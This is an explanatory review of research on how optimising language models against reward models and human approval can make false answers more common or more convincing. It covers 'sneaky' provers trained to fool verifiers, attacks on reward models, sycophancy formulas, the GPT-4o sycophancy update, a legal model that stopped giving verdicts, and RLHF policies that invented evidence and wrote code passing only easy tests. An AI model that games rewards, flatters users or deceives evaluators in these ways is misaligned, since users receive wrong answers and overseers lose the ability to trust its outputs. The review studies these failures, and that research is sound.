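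Later verifiers were harder to fool. The team tested them by training new provers in only the sneaky role and counting the steps until an attack succeeded. For two of the attacks, success meant that at least 95% of the solutions were wrong while scoring as high as right ones. When the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, some attacks kept succeeding until the fifth round. When it had a hundredth, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

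Another attack, much closer to ordinary RLHF, rewarded the prover only with the verifier's score and gave it no instruction to be right or wrong. The prover's accuracy could still fall below 20%, so rewarding high scores alone can push a policy towards wrong solutions. Repeating this procedure and retraining the verifier on the results generally delayed the drop in accuracy.

The verifiers also got better over the rounds at choosing among ordinary solutions. The team tested this by giving each verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from that round's helpful prover and checking whether its top choice was right. The improvement suggests that the verifiers had learned more than how to recognise one particular attack.

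The wrong solutions generally became subtler as the verifier improved. An early one added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours to 150 minutes and gave a final answer of 33. A later one calculated how much paint was needed for 1,150 square feet, with each gallon covering 400. Its only mistake was to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three. When GPT-4 graded the solutions piece by piece, the worst piece of each solution still got a very low mark on average, but the average mark over all the pieces rose from round to round. At least one late solution still contained an obvious error, claiming that November has 11 days.

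Kirchner and colleagues also showed sneaky solutions to ten people, who had one minute to judge each. Their accuracy started fairly high but fell over the rounds, so solutions that were harder for the small verifier also seemed harder for people. This pilot study had a serious flaw, however, because participants saw the rounds in order over about a month. The researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Fatigue could explain the fall, but learning cannot easily do so because it should have made people more accurate.

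The larger human study avoided this problem by assigning solutions at random. It collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds for each solution. They became more accurate and faster over the rounds. But the study used only solutions from the helpful role and from comparison models, so none of its wrong solutions were written to deceive. There is therefore fairly good evidence that training against a verifier helps people check an honest model, but only weak evidence that the sneaky solutions also fooled people.

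### High scores for odd answers

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, ran a similar search against three general-purpose reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time. They trained a policy to write answers that the target reward model scored higher than an ordinary answer but another reward model scored very low. Four people then compared these answers with ordinary ones without knowing which method had produced them. An attack counted as a success if the target scored one answer higher and the human judge preferred the other.

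By this measure, the attacks succeeded in 100% of 50 comparisons for Skywork-Gemma-27B, 83% for Llama-Nemotron-70B and 79% for Nemotron-340B. Training a policy too long against each reward model succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time. In a separate test with a simulated human judge, the over-trained policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

Although these success rates are alarming, most of the winning answers were odd rather than false. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt and so made no false claim. Llama-Nemotron-70B rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle. Nemotron-340B rewarded text without punctuation, but removing punctuation does not make a true statement false. The human judges compared overall quality and did not check facts.

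The design of the search made this outcome likely. The researchers rewarded the policy for answers that another reward model scored low, which steered it towards mistakes peculiar to the target. A fluent falsehood that both reward models scored highly would have earned little reward. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss bad answers if all the reward models overrate them. We can therefore learn a lot from their results about how fragile reward models are, but almost nothing about the deception premium.

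### Selecting answers for persuasiveness

A search can also use people's reactions as its target. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. The researchers had trained some of the models to persuade, and in one version they used a reward model fitted to persuasiveness to select among possible replies. They checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models had made.

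Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also systematically made its claims less accurate, even without any reward for falsehood.

The false claims may not have made the replies more persuasive. The researchers attribute much of the gain to the models' ability to find and use information quickly. A model that puts more factual claims into a reply may persuade through the amount of evidence, while also making more mistakes. If checking could remove the errors without making the replies less persuasive, the premium might be zero or negative even though accuracy fell.

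Still, these replies worked on real people, which gibberish would not. The study therefore gives better evidence than the attacks on reward models do that optimising for human approval could make answers less accurate without making them look bad.

### Fooling the reward model and fooling a person

The strength of the reward model seems to partly determine whether a search finds gibberish or a convincing error. In the experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, training against a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power produced repetitive text about introducing "useful concepts" and "useful notations". A stronger verifier already trained on such nonsense would give it a low score, which would push the prover toward smaller errors.

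The researchers tracked this change by testing how well a very small classifier could tell sneaky solutions from helpful ones. By the end of the first round, it was almost perfect, which suggests the two roles had developed clearly different styles. In the last round, it did little better than chance. Improving a reward model may therefore remove the obvious failures first and leave the ones people are more likely to miss.

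Disagreement between reward models helps detect gibberish, but not subtler faults. Bukharin and colleagues compared two reward models trained on the same data in a different order, and used a third to measure quality. Greater disagreement was strongly associated with lower quality on the adversarial answers (correlation −0.70), but barely on ordinary answers (−0.05). Two reward models that learned from raters who miss the same error will probably agree on the wrong answer.

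The remedies also differ. To train a reward model against odd answers, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of them with ordinary answers and added the pairs to its training data, with the ordinary answer marked as preferred. They needed no new human labels because the ordinary answer was almost certain to be better. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and policies could train against the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before getting worse. Its RewardBench score barely changed, from 83.3 to 84.0, so someone looking only at that benchmark would have seen little sign of the weakness or the repair.

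That shortcut would not work for the paint solution, because an ordinary answer from the policy might contain a worse mistake. Someone has to find the faulty division or compare the final answer with a known one. If a rater misses the error and prefers the solution for its clear explanation, training on that comparison would increase the reward for the false answer. The false paragraphs in the misconception study, which Sharma and colleagues selected from 4,096 attempts, pose the same problem because crowd-workers sometimes preferred them to the corrections.

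## When does stronger optimisation produce more false answers?

In the searches described so far, stronger optimisation sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes severely reduced it. Shapira and colleagues derive formulas for the direction and size of the change. They apply these formulas to sycophancy, but the formulas hold for any property that an answer either has or lacks, including being false.

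### The covariance formula

Take a single prompt and let *g* be 1 for a false answer and 0 for a true one. The average of *g* over the starting policy's answers, E[*g*], is its rate of false answers. Under the penalised objective, the ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(β*r*) and divides by a constant *Z*, the average of e^(β*r*) over the starting policy's answers. The new rate of false answers is therefore E[*g* e^(β*r*)] / *Z*, and subtracting the old rate gives

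new rate − old rate = (E[*g* e^(β*r*)] − E[*g*] · *Z*) / *Z* = Cov(*g*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*.

*Z* is always positive, so the change in the share of false answers has the same sign as the covariance. False answers become more common exactly when their average e^(β*r*) is higher than that of the true answers.

The formula is easier to use with the two groups written out. Let *p* be the starting share of false answers, and let *M*_false and *M*_true be the average of e^(β*r*) within each group. Then

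new rate − old rate = *p*(1 − *p*)(*M*_false − *M*_true) / *Z*.

Suppose that 30% of the starting policy's answers are false, that every false answer scores 1 and that every true one scores 0.5. At β = 1, *M*_false is e, or about 2.72, *M*_true is about 1.65, and *Z* is about 1.97. The share of false answers rises by 0.21 × 1.07 / 1.97, or about 0.114, from 30% to about 41%.

When β is small, e^(β*r*) is approximately 1 + β*r*, so the change is roughly β*p*(1 − *p*) times the mean reward gap. In the example, this gives a rise of 10.5 percentage points, close to the exact 11.4. The sign of the mean reward gap is therefore enough to predict the direction of the change under light optimisation.

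### Rare false answers and very high scores

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the policy's answers are evenly split between true and false, and it shrinks towards zero when nearly all of them are true or nearly all are false. If only 1 in 1,000 answers is false, the same scores at β = 1 raise the share of false answers from 0.10% to 0.16%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes hardly becomes more sycophantic.

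This protection is limited, because optimisation multiplies the odds of a false answer by *M*_false / *M*_true, however rare false answers were at the start. With a lead of 0.5, that factor is only 1.65 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 20, which would raise the share of false answers from 0.1% to 96%. In practice, a policy might never sample such a rare answer during training, and then it would not learn to repeat it.

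The effect can also reverse as β grows, because e^(β*r*) gives increasing weight to the highest scores. Suppose every true answer scores 1, while 99% of the false answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. The false answers average 0.05, so the mean reward gap is −0.95 and light optimisation makes the policy more truthful. Strong optimisation makes it less truthful, because it favours the false answers that score 5. The table compares this case with the two earlier ones.

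| β | 30% false at the start, all lead by 0.5 | 0.1% false at the start, all lead by 0.5 | 30% false at the start, a few score very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 0.13% | 22% |
| 1 | 41% | 0.16% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 0.21% | 65% |
| 2 | 54% | 0.27% | 93% |

In the last column, the share of false answers rises back above its starting level at a β of about 1.04. Shapira and colleagues prove the opposite case, in which a few excellent corrections eventually outweigh a mean gap that favours agreement. They also plot the scores of agreeing and corrective answers for three randomly chosen prompts. The distributions are skewed to different degrees, so the mean gap could be misleading on real prompts too.

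A single quantity connects this result to the deception premium. Define the effective lead of false answers as

*L*(β) = (1/β) · log(*M*_false / *M*_true).

If every false answer outscored every true one by exactly *L*(β), optimisation would have the same effect as it does with the actual scores. *L*(β) approaches the mean reward gap as β approaches zero. As β grows without limit, it approaches the highest false score minus the highest true score, which is the premium restricted to answers the starting policy can give. In the last example, *L*(β) is close to −0.95 at very small β, about −0.09 at β = 1 and +1.70 at β = 2, and it rises towards +4. Whether the mean reward gap or the premium is the better guide therefore depends on how hard a developer optimises.

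### Adding up over many prompts

Developers usually care about the rate of false answers over many prompts, and the reward gap will favour false answers on some prompts and true answers on others. Suppose false answers score 0.5 higher than true ones on 35% of prompts and 0.5 lower on the other 65%, and the policy starts with a 30% chance of answering falsely on every prompt. The overall rate of false answers falls to about 28% at β = 1, returns to about 30% at β = 4 and reaches nearly 35% at β = 10.

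The rate of false answers falls at first because the reward model scores true answers higher on most prompts. With heavier optimisation, the policy becomes almost always right on those prompts and almost always wrong on the rest, so the overall rate approaches the share of prompts where a false answer scores higher. This rate could therefore stay at 30% while the errors became entirely predictable.

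### The same result for best-of-n

For best-of-n, the formula is

new rate − old rate = *n* · Cov(*g*, *U*^(*n*−1)),

where *U* is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. An answer wins if the other *n* − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability *U*^(*n*−1), and it can come up in any of the *n* draws. Apart from ties, this formula is exact, whereas real training only approximates the ideal policy in the first formula.

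When every false answer outscores every true one, a policy whose answers are 30% false returns a false answer 51% of the time with 2 draws and 76% with 4. A policy whose answers are 0.1% false returns one 1.6% of the time with 16 draws and 63% with 1,000. In the example where a few false answers score very high, the rate first drops to about 2% at 5 draws, because true answers outscore the many false ones that score 0. It rises back above 30% at 119 draws, because a larger sample is more likely to include one of the rare high-scoring false answers.

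### How biased judgements create the gap

Optimisation can amplify a reward's bias towards false answers but can't create that bias. Shapira and colleagues trace it to the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first answer's score minus the second's equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first. If the reward model has unlimited data and can fit the raters' preferences exactly, the mean reward gap over pairs of one false and one true answer therefore equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the false one.

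Light optimisation can reduce falsehood even when raters prefer the false answer most of the time. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false answer contains an obvious blunder. Raters then choose the false answer in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so light optimisation would reduce falsehood, mostly by removing the blunders.

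Real preferences may not fit any set of scores. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers, in which 98% of raters prefer *b* to *d*, 94% prefer *d* to *c*, and 64% prefer *c* to *b*. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. The average log-odds favour the agreeing answers by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores favour the corrective answers by 0.07.

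They also prove that a large enough bias persists when the fit is imperfect. If all the relevant win rates, real and fitted, lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are off by 3 percentage points on average, the gap must favour agreement once the average log-odds exceed 0.33, which corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer about 58% of the time. Sharma and colleagues estimated that agreement with the user moved the probability of a choice by at most about 6 percentage points from 50%. A bias of that size might be too small for this guarantee but could still produce a gap.

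Raters could favour agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder to the user, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's misconception. Shared misconceptions should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that feedback from prompt writers produces more sycophantic reward models than feedback from independent raters. They do not test this, although a test would require only judgements from both groups on the same answers.

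### Measured gaps in public reward models

The team measured how often the gap favours agreement using question-answering prompts that Sharma and colleagues had built from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA (a trivia collection) and other sets with known answers. In some prompts, the user suggests a false answer, as in "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". Others are short conversations in which the user rejects the assistant's first answer and asks, "Are you sure?"

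For each prompt, the team generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to put factual accuracy first. When the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and guessed yes, one answer began "Yes, you're basically right" and another "Actually, the correct answer is No". Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all the answers: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), an OpenLLaMA model (3 billion) and Beaver (7 billion).

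Agreement received a higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across all three reward models and the question sets, but slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts.

If a reward model's scores didn't depend on truth or agreement, about half the prompts would show a positive gap by chance. The 30–40% found here means that these reward models generally scored correction higher, but with many exceptions. Some exceptions are probably noise, since each average covers only 64 answers and the figure includes even the smallest gaps.

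Several features of the design could also raise or lower the figure. The two instructions produce different styles, and the team acknowledges that a reward model may respond to the encouraging tone of the agreeing answers as well as to the agreement. A policy told to be accurate can still get the facts wrong. The prompts also include "What is your favorite color?", which has no factual answer, and in one published template the user suggests the correct answer. If the 30–40% covers that template, part of it reflects agreement with true statements.

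The reward models are also small by current standards. The team takes the similar results from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters as a sign that a larger public reward model does not by itself solve the problem. But that range is narrow, and the three models also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the far larger models that leading developers use.

### How well the gap predicted behaviour

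The team next sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n with a different policy, a version of Llama 3 8B trained only to imitate good answers. As *n* grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction, so the measured sign predicted the direction of the change in both groups.

The theorem guarantees the direction of the change only for the policy whose answers are used to compute the covariance. The team measured the gap on answers that other policies wrote on request, so the theorem did not guarantee this result. The gap evidently carried over between policies. But the test used the same reward model for measuring and selecting, and it checked only the direction of the change for large groups of prompts, not whether bigger gaps produced bigger changes.

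There is less evidence from training. One public checkpoint, trained with PPO from the same Llama policy, was more sycophantic than that policy, but a single checkpoint can't show that the reward gap caused the increase. The measured gap favoured correction on most prompts, so light optimisation would more likely have reduced sycophancy overall, unless the gaps favouring agreement were larger or occurred on questions where the policy was less sure.

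Other studies that compare checkpoints from successive stages of training disagree about where sycophancy comes from. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints. Its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The researchers also trained 15 models on pairs in which one model had written all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the first model was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the trained model became, as one would expect if bias in the preference pairs drives the behaviour.

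*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) studied the same model family and reached a different conclusion. It measured how often a user's pressure led a model to a wrong answer on maths and medical questions. DPO added only 2.2 percentage points to that rate. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, added 8.0, and the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, added 11.7. The base models already had high rates before any of these stages.

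The two papers used different tests, and a model may become more likely to endorse an opinion without becoming much more likely to abandon a calculation. Earlier results were also mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while training for reasoning increased resistance to it. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that base models rarely give up a correct answer when a user merely challenges it, but post-trained models do.

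The rise of 11.7 points is hard to explain by learned rewards alone. A reward that checks the final answer should not favour false answers on the questions it checks. But a network shares its parameters across prompts, so training on checkable problems may change how it responds to a doubtful user elsewhere. The covariance formula can't predict this kind of change because it treats each prompt separately, as if training could change the answers to one without affecting the others.

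### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward on prompts that contain a false belief. They subtract a penalty λ from the score of every answer that endorses the belief and leave the other scores alone. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

λ = max(0, *L*(β)),

where *L*(β) is the effective lead of the agreeing answers. In the first example the penalty is 0.5 at β = 1, which cancels the lead exactly and keeps the share of false answers at 30%. In the example with a few very high scores, no penalty is necessary at β = 1, but at β = 2 it has to be 1.70. A developer who set the penalty from the mean gap would have set it at zero and seen the false share rise to 93%.

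The penalised policy is the closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting one. It therefore preserves as much as possible of RLHF's other effects. The penalty does not make the policy more truthful than it was at the start, so a policy that endorsed false beliefs 30% of the time would still do so.

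The correction requires knowing which users are wrong, because penalising agreement on every prompt would teach the policy to contradict users who are right. A developer could add false beliefs to questions with known answers, as the experiments do, but the policy's behaviour on ordinary questions would then depend on how well the training generalised. A separate penalty for each prompt would also take too many resources, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single λ for all of them. This stops agreement with false beliefs from increasing on average, but it can still increase on individual prompts.

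Training also needs an automatic detector of agreement, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. Users often imply their beliefs, and an answer can support a belief through its choice of facts, so the detector would have to distinguish neutral answers from subtle endorsements. A policy optimised to score well might replace "you're right" with three true facts that all support the user's belief.

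Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty themselves but cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which tested a similar correction. Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier of a network's internal activations, to recognise sycophancy in the Starling and UltraRM reward models. They subtracted the probe's output from the reward, with a weight that kept the original reward dominant, and used best-of-n to select among answers from OpenChat-3.5. The selected answers were less sycophantic, but best-of-n optimises less strongly against the probe than reinforcement learning would.

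### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company completed the release on 25 April, had noticed a problem by 27 April, and changed the model's system prompt that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals with different weights, and that the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

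The covariance formula shows how this could happen without a fault in any single signal. When a reward is a weighted sum of signals, its mean gap is the same weighted sum of their gaps. Suppose, using invented numbers that match the structure of OpenAI's explanation, that the main signal has a gap of −0.5, so it favours correction, and the user ratings have a gap of +0.8. With 20% of the weight on user ratings, the combined gap is −0.24 and light optimisation still reduces sycophancy. With 50%, the gap is +0.15 and the same training increases sycophancy. The sign changes at a weight of about 38%.

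Thumbs-up ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to favour agreement most. The episode fits their conjecture but does not test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data, and reported no experiment that separated their effects. It said each change had looked beneficial individually.

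OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Asking users which model they like is unlikely to reveal that a model has learned to please them, because the trial and the training signal both reward pleasing users.

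Most complaints were that the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI did not publish rates of false answers from before and after the update. The episode is therefore good evidence that reweighting feedback can make a deployed model more agreeable within one update, but only indirect evidence about factual accuracy.

### A legal model that stopped answering

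Optimisation may also push a policy towards giving no answer, either by declining or by never getting to one, instead of towards false answers. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based on three surface features: the number of case citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length. They did not fit this reward to human judgements, so the study shows what happens when a reward depends only on looking expert, but not how often learned reward models behave this way.

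The reward rose steadily during training. On 320 test questions from 16 tasks, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, while the share of responses that gave a readable yes or no fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Subtracting the correct answers from the readable ones leaves about 40% of responses with a wrong verdict before training and about 4% afterwards. By that count, optimisation made both false and correct answers much rarer.

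The policy was right in 66% of the roughly 35 cases where it still gave a verdict, compared with 56% before training. With so few cases, the true figure could be between 49% and 79%. On a smaller set of test questions, only 1 of the 5 remaining verdicts was right, so it is unclear whether the policy kept its legal ability.

Sahoo and Shenk call the behaviour strategic abstention and offer a proof that abstaining is optimal under such a reward. The proof assumes that adding a verdict does not change the citations, jargon or length. On that assumption, a long answer gets the same reward with or without a verdict, so abstaining at length does better only than short answers. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the average reward in the second half of training was about 1.0. Clear answers were therefore associated with low reward in part of the policy's output, and the covariance formula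 predicts that training will make such answers rarer.

A simpler explanation is that the length limit may have cut off many verdicts. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, the instructions asked for the verdict at the end, and the reward kept increasing with length beyond the limit. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot separate this explanation from a learned reluctance to commit, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which explanation is right. They also ran the experiment only once, with a single set of weights.

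The suggested remedies follow from either explanation. A developer could ask for the verdict first, stop rewarding added length before the response reaches the limit, or subtract a penalty when the verdict is missing. Rewarding correctness would also help, but the reward would have to exceed about 2 to make a short correct answer competitive with a long empty one.

Counting only verdicts may also miss falsehoods in the rest of the text. Citations rose from about 0.06 to 0.61 per response, and one case name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times in 84 responses. Every case name that Sahoo and Shenk extracted passed a format check, but they did not look the names up in a legal database. The trained policy may well have cited more cases that don't exist, even though it gave far fewer wrong verdicts.

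## Does RLHF make models better at misleading human evaluators?

High-scoring false answers do more harm if they also convince people. Developers can discard an answer they recognise as wrong, but an unnoticed error reaches users, and the human evaluators whose judgements ought to correct the reward model will endorse it instead.

The best-known test of whether RLHF makes models better at misleading human evaluators is by Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025). They asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, then compared those judgements with the ground truth. They were looking for U-Sophistry, or unintended sophistry, in which a model gets better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, although nobody designed the training to do this. They contrast it with I-Sophistry, in which researchers deliberately induce misleading behaviour through prompts, training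 data or a reward built to be exploited. The human test by Sharma and colleagues counts as I-Sophistry because they told the model to deceive.

Showing U-Sophistry requires evidence that wrong answers became more convincing and that ordinary training caused the change. The dispute over this study is mostly about whether ordinary training was the cause.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task uses QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Each question originally had four options, and three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer. Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the wrong option that people had chosen most often. The policy chooses one of the two and writes an argument for it.

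The second task uses APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The policy writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every unit test for the problem. Each problem has 34 tests on average.

The policy for the reading task was Llama 2 7B, which the team first trained to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B to imitate 2,148 correct programs. They then trained both policies further with PPO, using three different rewards:

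- The task-specific reward model for reading learned from 8,525 examples of people judging an answer and its argument. The judgements came from a 2024 study of AI debate by Khan and colleagues.
- The general reward model for reading learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and choose between two models' replies.
- The programming reward was not a learned model, because there were too few human judgements to train one. It gave a program full marks for passing the two easiest APPS tests, meaning those that the starting policy's programs passed most often.

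The programming reward was meant to imitate human checking. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, and the tests were simple. The evaluators' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with one another, 0.59 with the two-test reward, and only 0.49 with full correctness.

### How people judged the answers

The team started with 45 people for the reading task and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a training round, including some who simply agreed with the model. That left 35 evaluators for reading and 10 for programming. The reading evaluators, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The programming evaluators were students with Python experience. Both groups were probably harder to fool than ordinary users.

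For each task, the team sampled 250 questions and had evaluators judge the outputs from before and after RLHF. The evaluators didn't know which policy had produced an output, and none saw the same question twice. They had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program.

The reading evaluators could consult the passage, but they had little time. In three minutes, someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage (about 3,700 words). The programming evaluators could write and run their own tests.

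Evaluators gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The team counted anything above 50% as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection. Correct judgements earned more money, but the payments for programming also rewarded overconfidence. A correct judgement earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while an incorrect one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. Evaluators would therefore have maximised their expected pay by claiming full confidence whenever their chance of being right was above one in six. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

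### Approval rose without a gain in correctness

The table shows how the evaluators' judgements changed after RLHF. The error rate is the share of all outputs that evaluators misjudged, in either direction.

| Reward used in training | Approval | Error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
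| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on questions that both policies got wrong. Otherwise, the rate could have risen even if no wrong answer had become more convincing. For example, if RLHF had corrected the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones, people would have accepted a larger share of the remaining mistakes. Comparing the same questions prevents this. The restriction works especially well for reading, where each question has only one wrong option, so when both policies are wrong, they have chosen the same false answer and only their arguments differ.

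The restriction also leaves fewer questions. The team sampled 200 of the 250 questions from those on which the two policies were both right or both wrong, and balanced the two groups. Each false-positive rate is therefore based on roughly 100 questions. If one person judged each output, which fits the study's total of 150 hours, the 24-point rise for the task-specific reward has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 37 points. For programming, the interval is about 5 to 32 points. The rates fairly clearly rose, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

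### Which outputs gained approval

The published figures also allow a rough calculation of how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Let *A* be the approval rate, *e* the error rate and *c* the share of outputs that are correct. Approved outputs are either right or wrong, and misjudged outputs are either wrong ones that people approved or right ones that they rejected. It follows that

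share of outputs that are wrong and approved = (*A* + *e* − *c*) / 2.

For the general reward, approval (*A*) rose by 9.4 points, evaluator error (*e*) rose by 7.4 and correctness (*c*) fell by 1.8. The share of outputs that were wrong but approved therefore rose by 9.3 points, while the share that were right and approved rose by 0.1. Practically all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. The same is true in programming if correctness did not change.

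With the task-specific reward, evaluators also became less likely to approve right answers. Assuming correctness stayed the same, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 percentage points as a share of all answers, while approved right answers fell by 4.8 points.

The false-positive rate covers only wrong answers, but for the reading task, the gap between the approval rates for right and wrong answers can be estimated from the error rate, *e*. When exactly half of the answers are right, the approval rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones equals 1 − 2*e*, and about half of the policy's answers were right. Before training with the task-specific reward, evaluators approved right answers about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Afterwards, they approved wrong answers about 17 points more often. With the general reward, the gap in favor of right answers shrank from about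 18 points to 4. Each of these gaps could be off by 12 points or more in either direction, so the reversal is less certain than the overall decline.

This gap is the human counterpart of the mean reward gap rather than the deception premium, because nobody searched for the most convincing true argument.

### How the wrong outputs persuaded people

To find out why the outputs were more convincing, Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments alongside the answers. In the reading task, both policies invented evidence. The starting policy's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained policy's seemed to support its answer. In one case, the trained policy argued that redirecting funds to open-access journals would increase publishers' funds. It gave long quotations with figures for the economic benefits of open access, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated.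 The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics.

The trained policy's arguments were also more consistent. The starting policy might defend option A for several sentences and then give reasons for option B, which made the error easy to notice. Logical gaps in the trained policy's arguments were usually subtler. The trained policy also quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked the quotation.

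In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. On one problem, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the starting policy's passed 58.3%. The evaluator still approved the trained policy's program because it passed every test they had tried.

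Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that it learned to write programs that handle simple inputs, because the reward checked only the two easiest tests. People also tend to test programs on simple inputs, so the policy's programs would pass their tests even if it had not learned to predict them.

The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, by two standard measures. This made them harder to follow, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. The programs also contained fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

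The researchers analyzed the arguments informally. They chose the examples themselves and don't report how often each tactic occurred, so we can't tell how much invented quotations contributed compared with consistency or subtler reasoning.

### Checks on evaluators and training

Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate before and after RLHF to check whether a few gullible evaluators had produced the whole effect. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. Tests of the average rise gave *p*-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is the weakest because it rests on only ten people.

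Evaluators did not seem to put less effort into judging the trained policy. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both policies. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

As a control, the team also trained the policies on true correctness. It rewarded the reading policy only for choosing the right option and the programming policy only for passing every test. On 160 of the 250 questions, correctness rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. The reading policy got no reward for better arguments, and evaluators often marked its arguments as unsure.

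The control shows that reinforcement learning makes wrong outputs this convincing only with some rewards, but it doesn't show what was wrong with those rewards. They might have reproduced human weaknesses present in the judgements they were trained on, or they might have lacked the information needed to recognise a right answer. The control can't distinguish between these explanations because the reward for correctness had neither problem.

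### A probe that failed to detect wrong outputs

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect U-Sophistry from the model's internal activations. They adapted a probe that had worked on "sleeper agents", which are models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears in the prompt. To build the original probe, its developers asked a model whether it was a helpful AI and recorded its activations with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and projecting the activations on a new output onto this direction gives a score for how suspicious the output is.

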